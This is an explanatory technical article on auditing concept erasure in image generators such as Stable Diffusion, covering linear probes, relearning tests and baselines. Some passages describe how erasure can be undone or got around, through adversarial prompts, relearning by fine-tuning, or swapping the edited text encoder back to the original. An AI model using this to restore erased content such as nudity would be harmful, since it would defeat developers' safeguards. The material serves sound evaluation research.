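# Measuring How Deeply a Concept Has Been Erased from an Image Generator: Internal Probes, Relearning Cost and Weight Distance

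## What it means for a concept to be removed or only suppressed

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as church buildings, Van Gogh's style, a celebrity's face or nudity. Image generators learn from huge collections of web images that nobody has fully checked, so they pick up material that may be illegal or that developers or artists may object to. Training a new generator on cleaned data is very expensive, while editing an existing one usually takes minutes.

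Researchers mostly judge whether an edit has erased a concept by prompting the edited model and looking at the pictures. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, point out that a concept can be absent from those pictures but still present in the model. A concept is suppressed if it stops appearing under ordinary prompts but the model still holds what it needs to produce it. Removal is a stronger outcome, in which the model is no closer to producing the concept than a comparable model that never trained on it.

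### From a prompt to an image

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image generators, particularly version 1.4 from 2022. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses version 1.4 for its main experiments. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, meaning it composes the image in a compressed form (the latent), which a decoder then turns into pixels.

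Given the prompt "a photo of a church", a text encoder first turns the words into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The denoiser, a U-Net, then starts from a latent of pure random noise. It estimates the noise in the latent, a sampling rule subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the denoiser. After perhaps 50 rounds, the latent is clean. The random seed sets the starting noise, so one prompt can produce many different churches.

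The denoiser acquires this skill from images with known noise added. Let $z_t$ be the latent of a training image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ the added noise, $c$ the prompt's vectors and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a denoiser with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the noise-prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The prompt influences the image through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each position in the emerging image forms a query. Each word vector $c$ is multiplied by two matrices to give a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$. The closer a word's key matches the query, the more that word's value contributes to that position. The result is an activation, the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. The text vectors describe what the prompt asks for. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention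 Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the activation as reflecting how that request is expressed inside the denoising computation. A concept can be altered in the activation even when it is intact in the text vectors.

One more device matters for everything that follows. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

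$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term steers sampling towards images that are plausible in general, and the bracketed term steers it towards images that fit the prompt. The guidance scale $\alpha$ is typically 7.5 in erasure experiments.

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) work with newer generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, whose denoisers are transformers, and Infinity, which predicts an image at successively finer scales instead of denoising it. They note that most evaluations of training-based erasure concern U-Nets. Findings about how deeply concepts are erased therefore rest largely on an older architecture.

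### Where erasure methods make their change

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, turns guidance against the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and fine-tune a second copy towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

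Here $c$ is the concept's name and $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracket from the guidance formula now has a minus sign in front, so the word "church" pushes the image away from churches. The original model provides all the training targets, so the method needs no images. Training takes 1,000 updates, each on one partly denoised sample.

The outcome depends on which weights are fine-tuned. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers. When the target is Van Gogh, it removes his style from images whose prompts name him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u fine-tunes only the other denoiser layers, which help to form a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Its effect is global, so it also removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention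 it.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrite the key and value matrices of cross-attention. For a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, they look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

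The target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for some other concept. An artist's name, for instance, gets the output that used to belong to "art". This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is a formula. Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the vectors of the concepts to edit, the columns of $V$ their targets, and the columns of $B$ the vectors of the concepts to preserve. Then

$$W = \left(V A^\top + W^{\text{old}} B B^\top\right)\left(A A^\top + B B^\top\right)^{-1}$$

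The edit takes less than a minute. It changes only the signal the denoiser receives for a word, so every layer that used to turn the signal for "church" into walls and a steeple is unchanged.

The text encoder mixes information across the prompt, so the vectors for surrounding words also carry some of a word's meaning. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore rewrites the key and value matrices so that the surrounding words no longer carry the concept, then trains a small low-rank correction to the same matrices for the concept's own words.

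Other methods leave the denoiser's original weights unchanged. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) inserts a small "eraser" module after each cross-attention layer and trains only these modules, using ESD's target. They amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters. Other methods edit the text encoder. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), lists AdvUnlearn, SafeText and a few-shot method that updates some of the encoder's layers with four images per concept. However clean the samples look, these edits only suppress the concept, because anyone who holds the files can restore the original model by deleting Receler's modules or swapping the old text encoder back in.

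### Why clean samples leave the matter open

ESD, UCE and MACE leave no separate component to remove. A set of generated images can't fully show whether they removed a concept or only suppressed it, because the set covers only some prompts, some seeds and one choice of sampler and guidance scale. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, used 79 everyday objects to compare prompts that name the object with long descriptions that avoid the name, such as one about a loyal companion with a wagging tail. A classifier then checked each image.

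| Model | Images without the object, prompt names it | Images without the object, long description |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 5.7% | 23.2% |
| with ESD | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| with UCE | 82.6% | 73.8% |
| with MACE | 98.6% | 70.5% |

After erasure with MACE, the object still appears in 1.4% of images when the prompt names it and in 29.5% when the prompt describes it. The ranking of the three methods also changes with the type of prompt, as UCE ranks last on names and first on descriptions.

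A concept can also be missing from an image because the prompt would rarely have produced it even before erasure. When Wei and colleagues described celebrities without naming them, the unedited model failed to produce the right face 92.5% of the time. An erasure method tested only on those prompts would seem highly effective even if it had not changed the model.

The number of test images also limits what an evaluation can show. Huang and colleagues test each erased object class on 150 images from simple prompts and 150 from paraphrases. If the concept appears in none of 150 images, its true rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence, which is a lot for a model that produces millions of images.

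Liu and Zhang (2025) formalize the gap in *Erased or Dormant?*. An erasure method typically aims for $p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0$ for every prompt $c$ in a limited set $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$, where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ contains the images that show the concept. This condition does not cover prompts outside the set or models whose weights differ slightly from $\theta$. Liu and Zhang conclude that a concept is not genuinely removed if small changes to the prompt and weights make the probability positive again. This test is demanding, perhaps too demanding, because it does not specify how small the changes must be or account for how a model without the concept would respond to them.

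### Steering away from a concept, or making it unlikely

When a prompt names an erased concept, the model draws something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws a coherent image even for a meaningless string like "asdf hjasfk". A coherent image without a dog, in response to "image of a dog", could therefore come from a model that no longer knows what dogs look like, or from one that still knows and has learned to draw something else.

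Lu and colleagues propose two conceptual models of what an edit might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's guidance, and what the model has learned about the concept may survive. This changes the bracketed term in the guidance formula, so the word "church" no longer steers the model towards churches, though they remain plausible images under the model. In destruction-based removal, as defined in the final version of the paper, the edit lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood and leaves guidance intact. This changes the formula's first term, so the word still steers the model towards churches, but they have become implausible and the model produces something similar instead.

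This implies that a model whose concept has been destroyed should keep replacing it with the same neighbouring concept, while a model that only avoids the concept should produce more varied replacements. ESD is derived from the aim of making images of the concept less probable in general, but its training target only constrains the model's prediction when it is given the concept's name, which suggests avoidance. UCE fits avoidance even better because it changes only how words influence the image. Lu and colleagues tested such expectations by trying to restore concepts in seven kinds of edited model. They caution that the distinction is not absolute, since some methods behaved like one type under one test and like the other under another.

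"Removal" in their second label also means something weaker than matching a model that was never trained on the concept. A model can become very unlikely to generate an image while keeping most of what it uses to draw it.

### Three questions about depth

"How deeply has the concept gone?" mixes at least three questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

A probe tests whether the concept can still be read from the model's activations. It is a small classifier that uses the frozen model's activations to predict whether the concept is present. A positive result does not establish that the model can still draw the concept. ESD and UCE leave the text encoder unchanged, so the denoiser still receives the same vectors for "church", and a probe may detect little more than the word's presence in the prompt.

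To test whether an edited model can still use the information it holds about a concept, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed and changes something else, for example by adding a vector to a layer's activations during generation. If erased churches reappear in the images, the model can at least respond to the concept. However, Shi and colleagues take their vector from the original model, so they accept that the edited model may be building the concept from information the vector supplies instead of recovering its own.

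A relearning test measures how easily the concept returns when the weights are allowed to change. The experimenter fine-tunes the edited model and counts the steps, images or computation needed before the concept reappears. This test most closely matches the practical worry about openly released models, which anyone can fine-tune. The distance between the original and edited weights is a less direct measure, used in the hope that a concept is harder to restore when the weights have changed more.

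None of these quantities has an obvious value that marks a concept as absent. A model may relearn a concept with little training simply because image generators are good at learning. The clearest evidence is in *Opt-In Art*, where Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator only on photographs, with hardly any art among them, and then fine-tuned small add-on weights on 9 to 50 paintings by a single artist. When study participants compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% preferred the fine-tuned model's rendering of the style. So if an erased model regains Van Gogh's style from twenty paintings, that by itself does not show that the model had retained it. By Liu and Zhang's criterion, even a model never trained on his work might count as one from which he was "not genuinely removed".

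### The never-trained model as reference

The zero point has to come from a comparable model whose training data lacked the concept. The concept then counts as removed if tests show that it is no easier to read, trigger or relearn in the erased model than in the never-trained one. A model can meet this definition and still produce the concept. A generator that never saw a dog might draw something dog-like from a detailed enough description. Some of the reappearances in EMMA could have happened this way, but the benchmark has no never-trained model to check against.

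This standard is stricter than the one many erasure methods aim for. Xie and colleagues distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training samples and imitate a model that never learned from them. They say erasure only has to stop the model from expressing the concept. But Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as removing the concept from the model's parameters, which would make the weights safe to distribute, and that claim should be held to the stricter standard.

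For a large generator, the reference model rarely exists, partly because training takes so much compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of the data, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, which is too much to repeat for each concept. Filtering also removes a concept incompletely. On 4,703 prompts known to elicit inappropriate images, Gandikota and colleagues' nudity detector flagged 417 images from version 2.0, against 796 from version 1.4. They add that a concept such as nudity or a painter's style may come from a large and unknown part of the training data, so there may be no list of images to leave out. It is also unclear where a concept ends. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch, and anyone choosing the reference model's training data would have to make the same decision.

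Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model is one of the few serious attempts to train an image generator without art at this scale. They filtered captions and images, trained both the denoiser and the network that compresses images from scratch, and replaced CLIP with BERT, a text-only language model, because CLIP may have absorbed visual knowledge of art. In a manual check of 10,000 of the remaining images, 0.71% still contained artwork, mostly sculptures and logos, and none contained a painting. Training took 11,432 GPU-hours. The model is only a rough stand-in for "Stable Diffusion 1.4 without art", because it was trained on about 9 million images instead of 600 million and uses a different text encoder. If an erased Stable Diffusion relearned a style faster than this model learned it, the cause could be leftover knowledge of the style or just better general training.

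## Training a classifier to find the concept in the model's activations

Training a probe for churches starts with two sets of prompts that are as similar as possible, except that only one set mentions churches. If every church prompt describes a sunny village and the others describe offices, a classifier can score perfectly by detecting sunshine. Shi and colleagues therefore write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for example by replacing "cat" with "dog".

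It can be hard to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) train an erasure method on pairs such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A probe trained on these pairs could succeed by detecting words for clothing rather than nudity. They build a second set by deleting the concept word, so "naked woman standing at the beach" becomes "woman standing at the beach". Deletion is cleaner, but it can leave prompts like "a woman taking a bath", which still suggest nudity.

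### From prompts to a score

Shi and colleagues check each pair before using it. The original model has to draw the concept when the prompt names it and leave it out when the prompt names the replacement. The erased model has to leave the concept out even when the prompt names it. Without that last check, a probe might score well only because the erasure had failed on some prompts.

They also group the pairs into families of similar scenes and assign each family entirely to training or testing. Otherwise "a church by a lake at dawn" could be a training prompt and "a church by a lake at dusk" a test prompt, and the probe could score well on the test by memorising the lake.

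The experimenter then runs the frozen model on every prompt and records the activation at one layer. It consists of several vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one per word in the text encoder or one per image position in the denoiser. Pooling turns them into a single vector, usually by averaging:

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Averaging discards the position of the concept, and a small church in the corner of an image may barely affect the result.

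The probe itself is usually a logistic regression, with one weight for each number in $h$:

$$P(\text{church} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. With $y_i = 1$ for a church prompt, $y_i = 0$ for its counterpart and $p_i$ for the predicted probability, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right] + \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

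The last term keeps the weights small. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces vectors of 768 numbers, and with 200 training prompts a linear classifier can almost always fit even random labels. Accuracy is therefore meaningful only on the held-out scenes.

A nearest-class-mean probe is simpler still. It averages the training vectors of the church prompts to get $\mu_+$ and those of the other prompts to get $\mu_-$, then assigns each test vector to the closer mean. Expanding the two squared distances shows that this is also a linear classifier, which answers "church" when

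$$h \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_+\|_2^2 - \|\mu_-\|_2^2\right)$$

A difference-of-means classifier uses the difference between the mean activations with and without churches as its direction. It has no fitted weights, so it is less prone to overfitting than logistic regression, but it can miss a concept that logistic regression would find, for example when the activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to churches.

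For text, one direction is often enough to detect a concept. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) erases concepts by editing the prompt's embedding, which is the set of vectors the text encoder produces for it. The method uses the cosine between that embedding and a direction for the concept. Scores for prompts with the concept were well separated from scores for prompts without it, and scores for rephrased prompts largely overlapped with those for prompts that used the concept's usual name.

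### Layers and words in the text encoder

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 transformer blocks, and the denoiser receives the output of the last one. The last block is therefore the natural place for a probe, but probes on earlier blocks can show where a difference first arises.

A layer where a concept can be read may still be a poor place to change it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, on the output of each block in turn. The autoencoder correctly recognised nearly 100% of the concepts meant to stay, whichever block it was trained on, but how well it erased concepts depended heavily on the block. At some early blocks nudity still appeared, and at several later ones an attempt to erase an artist's style added people to pictures that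 had none.

The choice of word also matters, because attention spreads information about a concept across the prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vectors for "woman" and "forest" therefore carry information about nudity, but the vector for the first "a" cannot. T5, a text encoder in newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, uses the words on both sides, so the vector at every position can carry that information.

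When Farashah and colleagues tried to erase nudity by changing only the vectors of the words that expressed it, adversarial prompts (prompts built to get around the erasure) still produced nudity 11.8% of the time on average. Changing the vectors of all the words reduced this to 1.1%. A probe on the concept's own word could therefore fall to chance accuracy while the neighbouring words still carried the concept. Averaging over all the words is safer, and separate probes for each position are more sensitive.

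### The place of the edit decides what a probe can show

ESD, UCE and MACE, as applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, change only the denoiser. The erased model keeps the original text encoder $\tau$, so any probe $f$ on the encoder's output gives the same result $f(\tau(p))$ for every prompt $p$ before and after erasure. The probe's accuracy therefore can't measure erasure, since it would stay the same even if the denoiser's weights were replaced with random numbers.

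The same erasure method can edit different parts of different models. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, apply their own formula and UCE's to the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in FLUX they apply both to the embedding layers of the text encoders. A probe on the text encoder therefore can't detect UCE's edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but may detect it in FLUX. Comparing the original and edited weights file by file shows which parts differ.

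Methods that edit only the text encoder have the opposite problem. HiRM is one of them. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, fine-tune only the first block of CLIP's text encoder, but they calculate the loss at the last block. In one version, for a prompt of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) the loss is

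$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t^{(L)} - c\,\hat{r}_t\right\|_2^2$$

where $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector for token $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. Lee and colleagues compared the 50 most active neurons for "Van Gogh" before and after the edit. The overlap, as the share of neurons common to both sets among all those in either, fell to 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, while it stayed high for other styles. A probe trained on the original encoder would very likely fail here.

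The denoiser, however, is unchanged. The original model is $M = G \circ \tau_0$, where $\tau_0$ is the original text encoder and $G$ is the rest of the generator. HiRM and TEA produce $G \circ \tau_\theta$, where $\tau_\theta$ is the edited encoder. Replacing $\tau_\theta$ with $\tau_0$ restores the original model's exact weights. This needs no training or images, and for HiRM it means restoring a single block. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a standard CLIP text encoder that anyone can download, so this doesn't require a copy of the original generator.

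Lee and colleagues show the same modularity by putting their erased CLIP encoder into FLUX without further training. The success rate of one set of adversarial prompts for nudity fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. FLUX also has a T5 encoder that HiRM doesn't change, which may explain part of the remaining success rate. With ESD alone, the rate on FLUX was 41.1%, and adding HiRM lowered it to 12.6%. After both edits, restoring the original encoder would still leave ESD's changes in the denoiser, so an experimenter would need to probe both the encoder and the denoiser.

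Encoder edits are still useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company controls which encoder it uses. TEA cuts the average success rate of adversarial prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1% after about five seconds of training. Farashah and colleagues' threat model explicitly excludes attackers who modify the weights. If the weights are openly released, the denoiser could still generate the concept as well as before, even if a probe on the text encoder performs at chance.

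### Separability and the risk of seeing the concept

TEA is useful for understanding probes because it comes with a bound that links a classifier's accuracy to the images. Let $\phi_c(y)$ be 1 if image $y$ shows concept $c$ and 0 otherwise. The concept risk of a model $M$ on a distribution of prompts $\mathcal{P}$ is the probability that the concept appears:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}}(M) = \Pr\left[\phi_c(y) = 1\right], \qquad y = M(p), \quad p \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{P}$$

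Let $\mathcal{P}_c$ be prompts that elicit the concept in the original model and $\mathcal{P}_{\neg c}$ prompts that do not. The edited encoder turns them into two distributions of embeddings, $D^c$ and $D^{\neg c}$. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers, the divergence between the two is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^{\neg c}, D^c) = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\Pr_{z \sim D^{\neg c}}[\eta(z)=1] - \Pr_{z \sim D^c}[\eta(z)=1]\right|$$

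It ranges from 0, when no classifier in the class can tell the embeddings apart, to 2, when one separates them perfectly. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_c}(M_\theta) \le \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_{\neg c}}(M_\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^{\neg c}, D^c)$$

To prove this, let $h^*(z)$ be the probability that the frozen denoiser draws the concept when it receives embedding $z$. The risk is the average of $h^*$, which equals the integral of $\Pr[h^*(z) > t]$ over $t$ from 0 to 1 because $h^*$ lies between 0 and 1. For each $t$, the rule "$h^*(z) > t$" is a classifier. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all these rules, the values of $\Pr[h^*(z) > t]$ under the two distributions differ by at most half the divergence for every $t$, and so do the two risks.

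The alignment term $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}}$ equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ on equal numbers of concept prompts and other prompts. If $a$ is 50%, the concept appears no more often on concept prompts than on the others. At 55% it can appear at most 10 percentage points more often, and at 75% at most 50 points more often.

A linear probe does not provide this guarantee, however. The bound requires a class of classifiers that contains the rules "$h^*(z) > t$", and $h^*$ describes the response of an entire denoiser, which is far from linear. A linear probe can fail to separate embeddings that the denoiser still tells apart. Its accuracy therefore tends to understate the divergence, so a low score is weaker evidence of erasure than the bound seems to imply.

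The inequality also permits a high risk when separability is high but doesn't imply one, because two sets of prompts can be easy to tell apart even when neither produces the concept. Farashah and colleagues' measurements illustrate this. For every layer of the text encoder, they averaged the word vectors, trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap) and converted its test error $\varepsilon$ to $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, an estimate of the divergence. In the original encoder, nudity prompts and their counterparts were separable at all layers. TEA lowered the estimate at every transformer layer, most strongly in the last ones. But when the comparison set consisted of unrelated everyday captions, the estimate stayed near its maximum of 2, even though TEA had almost eliminated the nudity. The result depends heavily on the comparison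 prompts, so a probe that contrasts church prompts with random captions will appear to detect a "surviving concept" after almost any edit.

They split the prompts at random, which can put near-copies of a scene in both the training and test sets. This would tend to raise all the scores, so the drop after TEA is probably real, but the absolute scores are less certain.

### Probing the denoiser

For edits like ESD and UCE, the probe has to be trained on the denoiser's activations. Linear probes of Stable Diffusion date back to *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), which tested whether the model represents the depth of a scene. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each, kept 617, and used 246 of those for training and 371 for testing. They used other models to label the main object and the depth in each finished image, then trained a separate probe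 for each of 16 self-attention layers at each step. Each probe made a prediction for every position in the image.

The Dice coefficient measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the last step, probes on the layers in the second half of the denoiser averaged 0.85 for the main object. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the decoded image still looked mostly like noise. Using the probes to alter the activations also moved objects in the image, which is evidence that the model used this information.

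There are few published results of this kind for erased models. Farashah and colleagues' curves cover the text encoder, and there seem to be no published linear-probe accuracies for an erased denoiser. The rest of the method therefore draws on work on unedited models, related audits and the structure of the network.

**Which block.** Shi and colleagues rank the denoiser's blocks by their response to the concept in the original model. For each prompt pair and seed, $\delta_\ell$ is the difference between the pooled activations of block $\ell$ with and without the concept, and $\bar{h}^-_\ell$ is the activation without it. They use two rankings:

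$$\text{contrast}(\ell) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\delta_\ell]\|_2}{\|\text{Std}[\delta_\ell]\|_2} \qquad\qquad \text{rel}(\ell) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\delta_\ell]\|_2}{\mathbb{E}\|\bar{h}^-_\ell\|_2}$$

The first favours blocks that respond consistently, and the second favours blocks whose response is large compared with ordinary activity. Both use only the original model's activations on scenes set aside for this purpose, so nobody can pick the block that makes the erasure look best or worst.

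The probed block also has to come after the first edited layer. With UCE, the original and edited denoisers have identical activations before their first cross-attention layer if their inputs are identical. A probe there can't detect the edit, just as a probe on an unedited text encoder can't.

The source of the information in the activations changes with the noise level. At the first step, the latent is pure noise, so everything the activations contain about churches comes from the prompt. Near the end, the latent already holds an almost finished picture. Intermediate levels are often the most informative, but accuracies from different steps shouldn't be averaged because the source of the information differs.

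Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser both with the prompt (the conditional branch) and without it (the unconditional branch). In the conditional branch, the denoiser receives the vectors for "church", so a probe can succeed by detecting the word. The unconditional branch never receives the word, so any information it carries about churches must have come through the latent.

To isolate the effect of the edited weights on the activations, the original and erased models must receive the same latent, noise level and text vectors. Suppose each model instead denoises its own latent, starting from the same noise with the prompt "a photo of a church". After ten steps, the original model's latent contains the beginnings of a church and the erased model's contains the beginnings of something else. Any difference between their activations could then come from the different inputs as well as the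 edited weights.

Shi and colleagues tested how much this matters for a model from which UCE had erased the concept "cat". At each of three blocks, they selected the ten sparse-autoencoder features that were most specific to cats and most weakened by the edit. They did this once with each model following its own path and once with both models receiving the original model's inputs. The two selections shared only 2, 2 and 4 features at the three blocks. The weakening was visible both ways, but which features were selected depended strongly on the latents.

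Even when the two models receive identical inputs, the two prompts of a pair can still lead to different latents. If the church examples use latents from church pictures and the barn examples use latents from barn pictures, the probe may be detecting what is already in the input. Using the same latent for both prompts prevents this, but leaves the word as the only difference between the examples. If the prompt is also empty, the activations are identical and there is nothing to classify. The concept therefore always has to be supplied as a word or a picture, and a denoiser probe measures how much of that signal is still readable at some point in the network.

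Chen and colleagues have a good check for the picture route. They also probed the network that converts between latents and pixels, which receives the same latents but takes no part in denoising. At step 5, the probe on this network had a Dice coefficient of 0.15 for the main object, against 0.84 for the probe on the denoiser, so the denoiser was clearly adding information. At step 15 the figures were 0.71 and 0.85, so by then most of what the denoiser probe found was available from the latent alone.

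The same caution applies to any test that gives an erased model a picture of the concept. Lu and colleagues do this deliberately when they let erased models finish images that the original model began. *TINA+* (2026) searches for starting noise that leads an erased model back to a given picture. It found that an older version of this search could produce recognisable images of the target even with a randomly initialised denoiser. That denoiser had learned nothing, so the concept must have come from the picture.

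### Using the denoiser as its own classifier

There is a way to classify without training a probe. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, start from the fact that a denoiser predicts noise better when the prompt fits the image. They add noise to an image, let the denoiser predict that noise under each candidate prompt, and repeat this for many noise samples and noise levels. The average error for prompt $c$ is

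$$e(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_i}, c, t_i)\right\|_2^2$$

and the prompt with the lowest error wins. This is the training loss from earlier, now computed for one image. Up to a constant, the negative error approximates the logarithm of the image's likelihood given the prompt. With two equally likely candidates, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{church} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,e(\text{church}) - e(\text{barn})}}$$

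The errors vary greatly between noise samples, but the difference in error between two prompts on the same sample varies much less, so Li and colleagues use the same samples for every prompt. On a dataset of pet breeds, the best single noise level was step 500 of 1,000, though spreading the samples evenly over all levels worked better than taking them all at step 500. Later work listed in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) weights the noise levels differently and finds that results are sensitive to the weighting and to the type of image.

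*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that the main practical drawback is having to run the model several times for every candidate. Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds per image to choose among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Running time is hardly an obstacle in an audit, because a test of "church" against "barn" has only two candidates.

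A drop in the classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret, because ESD and UCE can both cause one by disconnecting the name "church" from the concept, whether or not the model can still draw a church. ESD's training target raises the error $e(\text{church})$ on pictures of churches, so the classifier may choose "barn" instead. UCE can give "church" the keys and values of another word, which makes the errors for the two words nearly equal.

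The error with an empty prompt is more informative. It gives an approximate measure of the probability the model assigns to the image without a prompt, which should fall under Lu and colleagues' destruction-based removal. An experimenter could compute this error on the same church photographs for the original and the erased model. A higher error after erasure for churches but not for barns would suggest that church images themselves have become less likely, while a higher error for both would suggest general damage to the model.

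### Controls and a corrected score

A probe accuracy of 81% is meaningful only relative to a baseline. The first baseline is chance, which is 50% for matched pairs but higher for unbalanced classes. If 80% of the test prompts lack churches, a probe that always answers "no church" is 80% accurate.

Training a probe on random labels tests the probe itself. If the experimenter shuffles the training labels and the probe still clearly beats chance on the held-out scenes, information has leaked between the two sets. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a tougher version for language models, called control tasks. They gave each word a random label and kept it fixed in training and testing, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They then subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. For image prompts, the equivalent would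 be to sort about 40 objects into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to tell the groups apart in new scenes. If it reaches 90%, a similar score for churches against barns shows mainly that the probe can learn any distinction between words. Hewitt and Liang found that more flexible probes were often less selective, which is a reason to stay with linear ones.

Training a classifier on an untrained denoiser's activations shows how much it can read without the denoiser having learned anything. Random layers scramble their input but don't erase it, so some of the difference between "church" and "barn" survives. Chen and colleagues' probes reached a Dice coefficient of at most 0.30 on a randomly initialised denoiser, compared with 0.85 on the trained one. In an erasure audit, the untrained denoiser should receive text vectors from the normal, trained text encoder, because the control measures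 how much information about the word passes through the random layers.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to reuse the original model's probe or train a new one on the erased model. Reusing it tests whether the concept is still encoded in the same direction. If an edit only flipped the sign of that direction, the old probe's accuracy would fall towards 0%, while a new probe would be as accurate as the original was. But if the edit makes the model draw castles whenever the prompt says "church", a new probe can separate "church" prompts from "barn" prompts by detecting castles rather than churches. Adding prompts that ask for castles would reveal this, because the probe should fail to tell them apart from the "church" prompts. It makes sense to report the accuracy of both probes.

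| Original model's probe, reused | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the signal is largely intact |
| near chance | high | the signal has moved, or the new probe detects the replacement |
| near chance | near chance | no linear signal at this layer, though there may be one elsewhere |
| high | near chance | too little training data for the new probe, or an error |

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose new probes, tested on 200 held-out prompts, are 96% accurate on the original model, 81% on the erased model and 62% on an untrained denoiser. The share of the signal that survives is

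$$S = \frac{A_{\text{erased}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The uncorrected ratio, 81/96, suggests that 84% of the signal is left. Using chance as the baseline lowers this to $(81-50)/(96-50)$, or 67%, and using the untrained denoiser lowers it to $(81-62)/(96-62)$, or 56%. Sampling error is also large. If the three accuracies are independent, the 95% interval around the 56% estimate runs from roughly 37% to 75%, and it would be wider if prompts from the same scene family tend to succeed or fail together.

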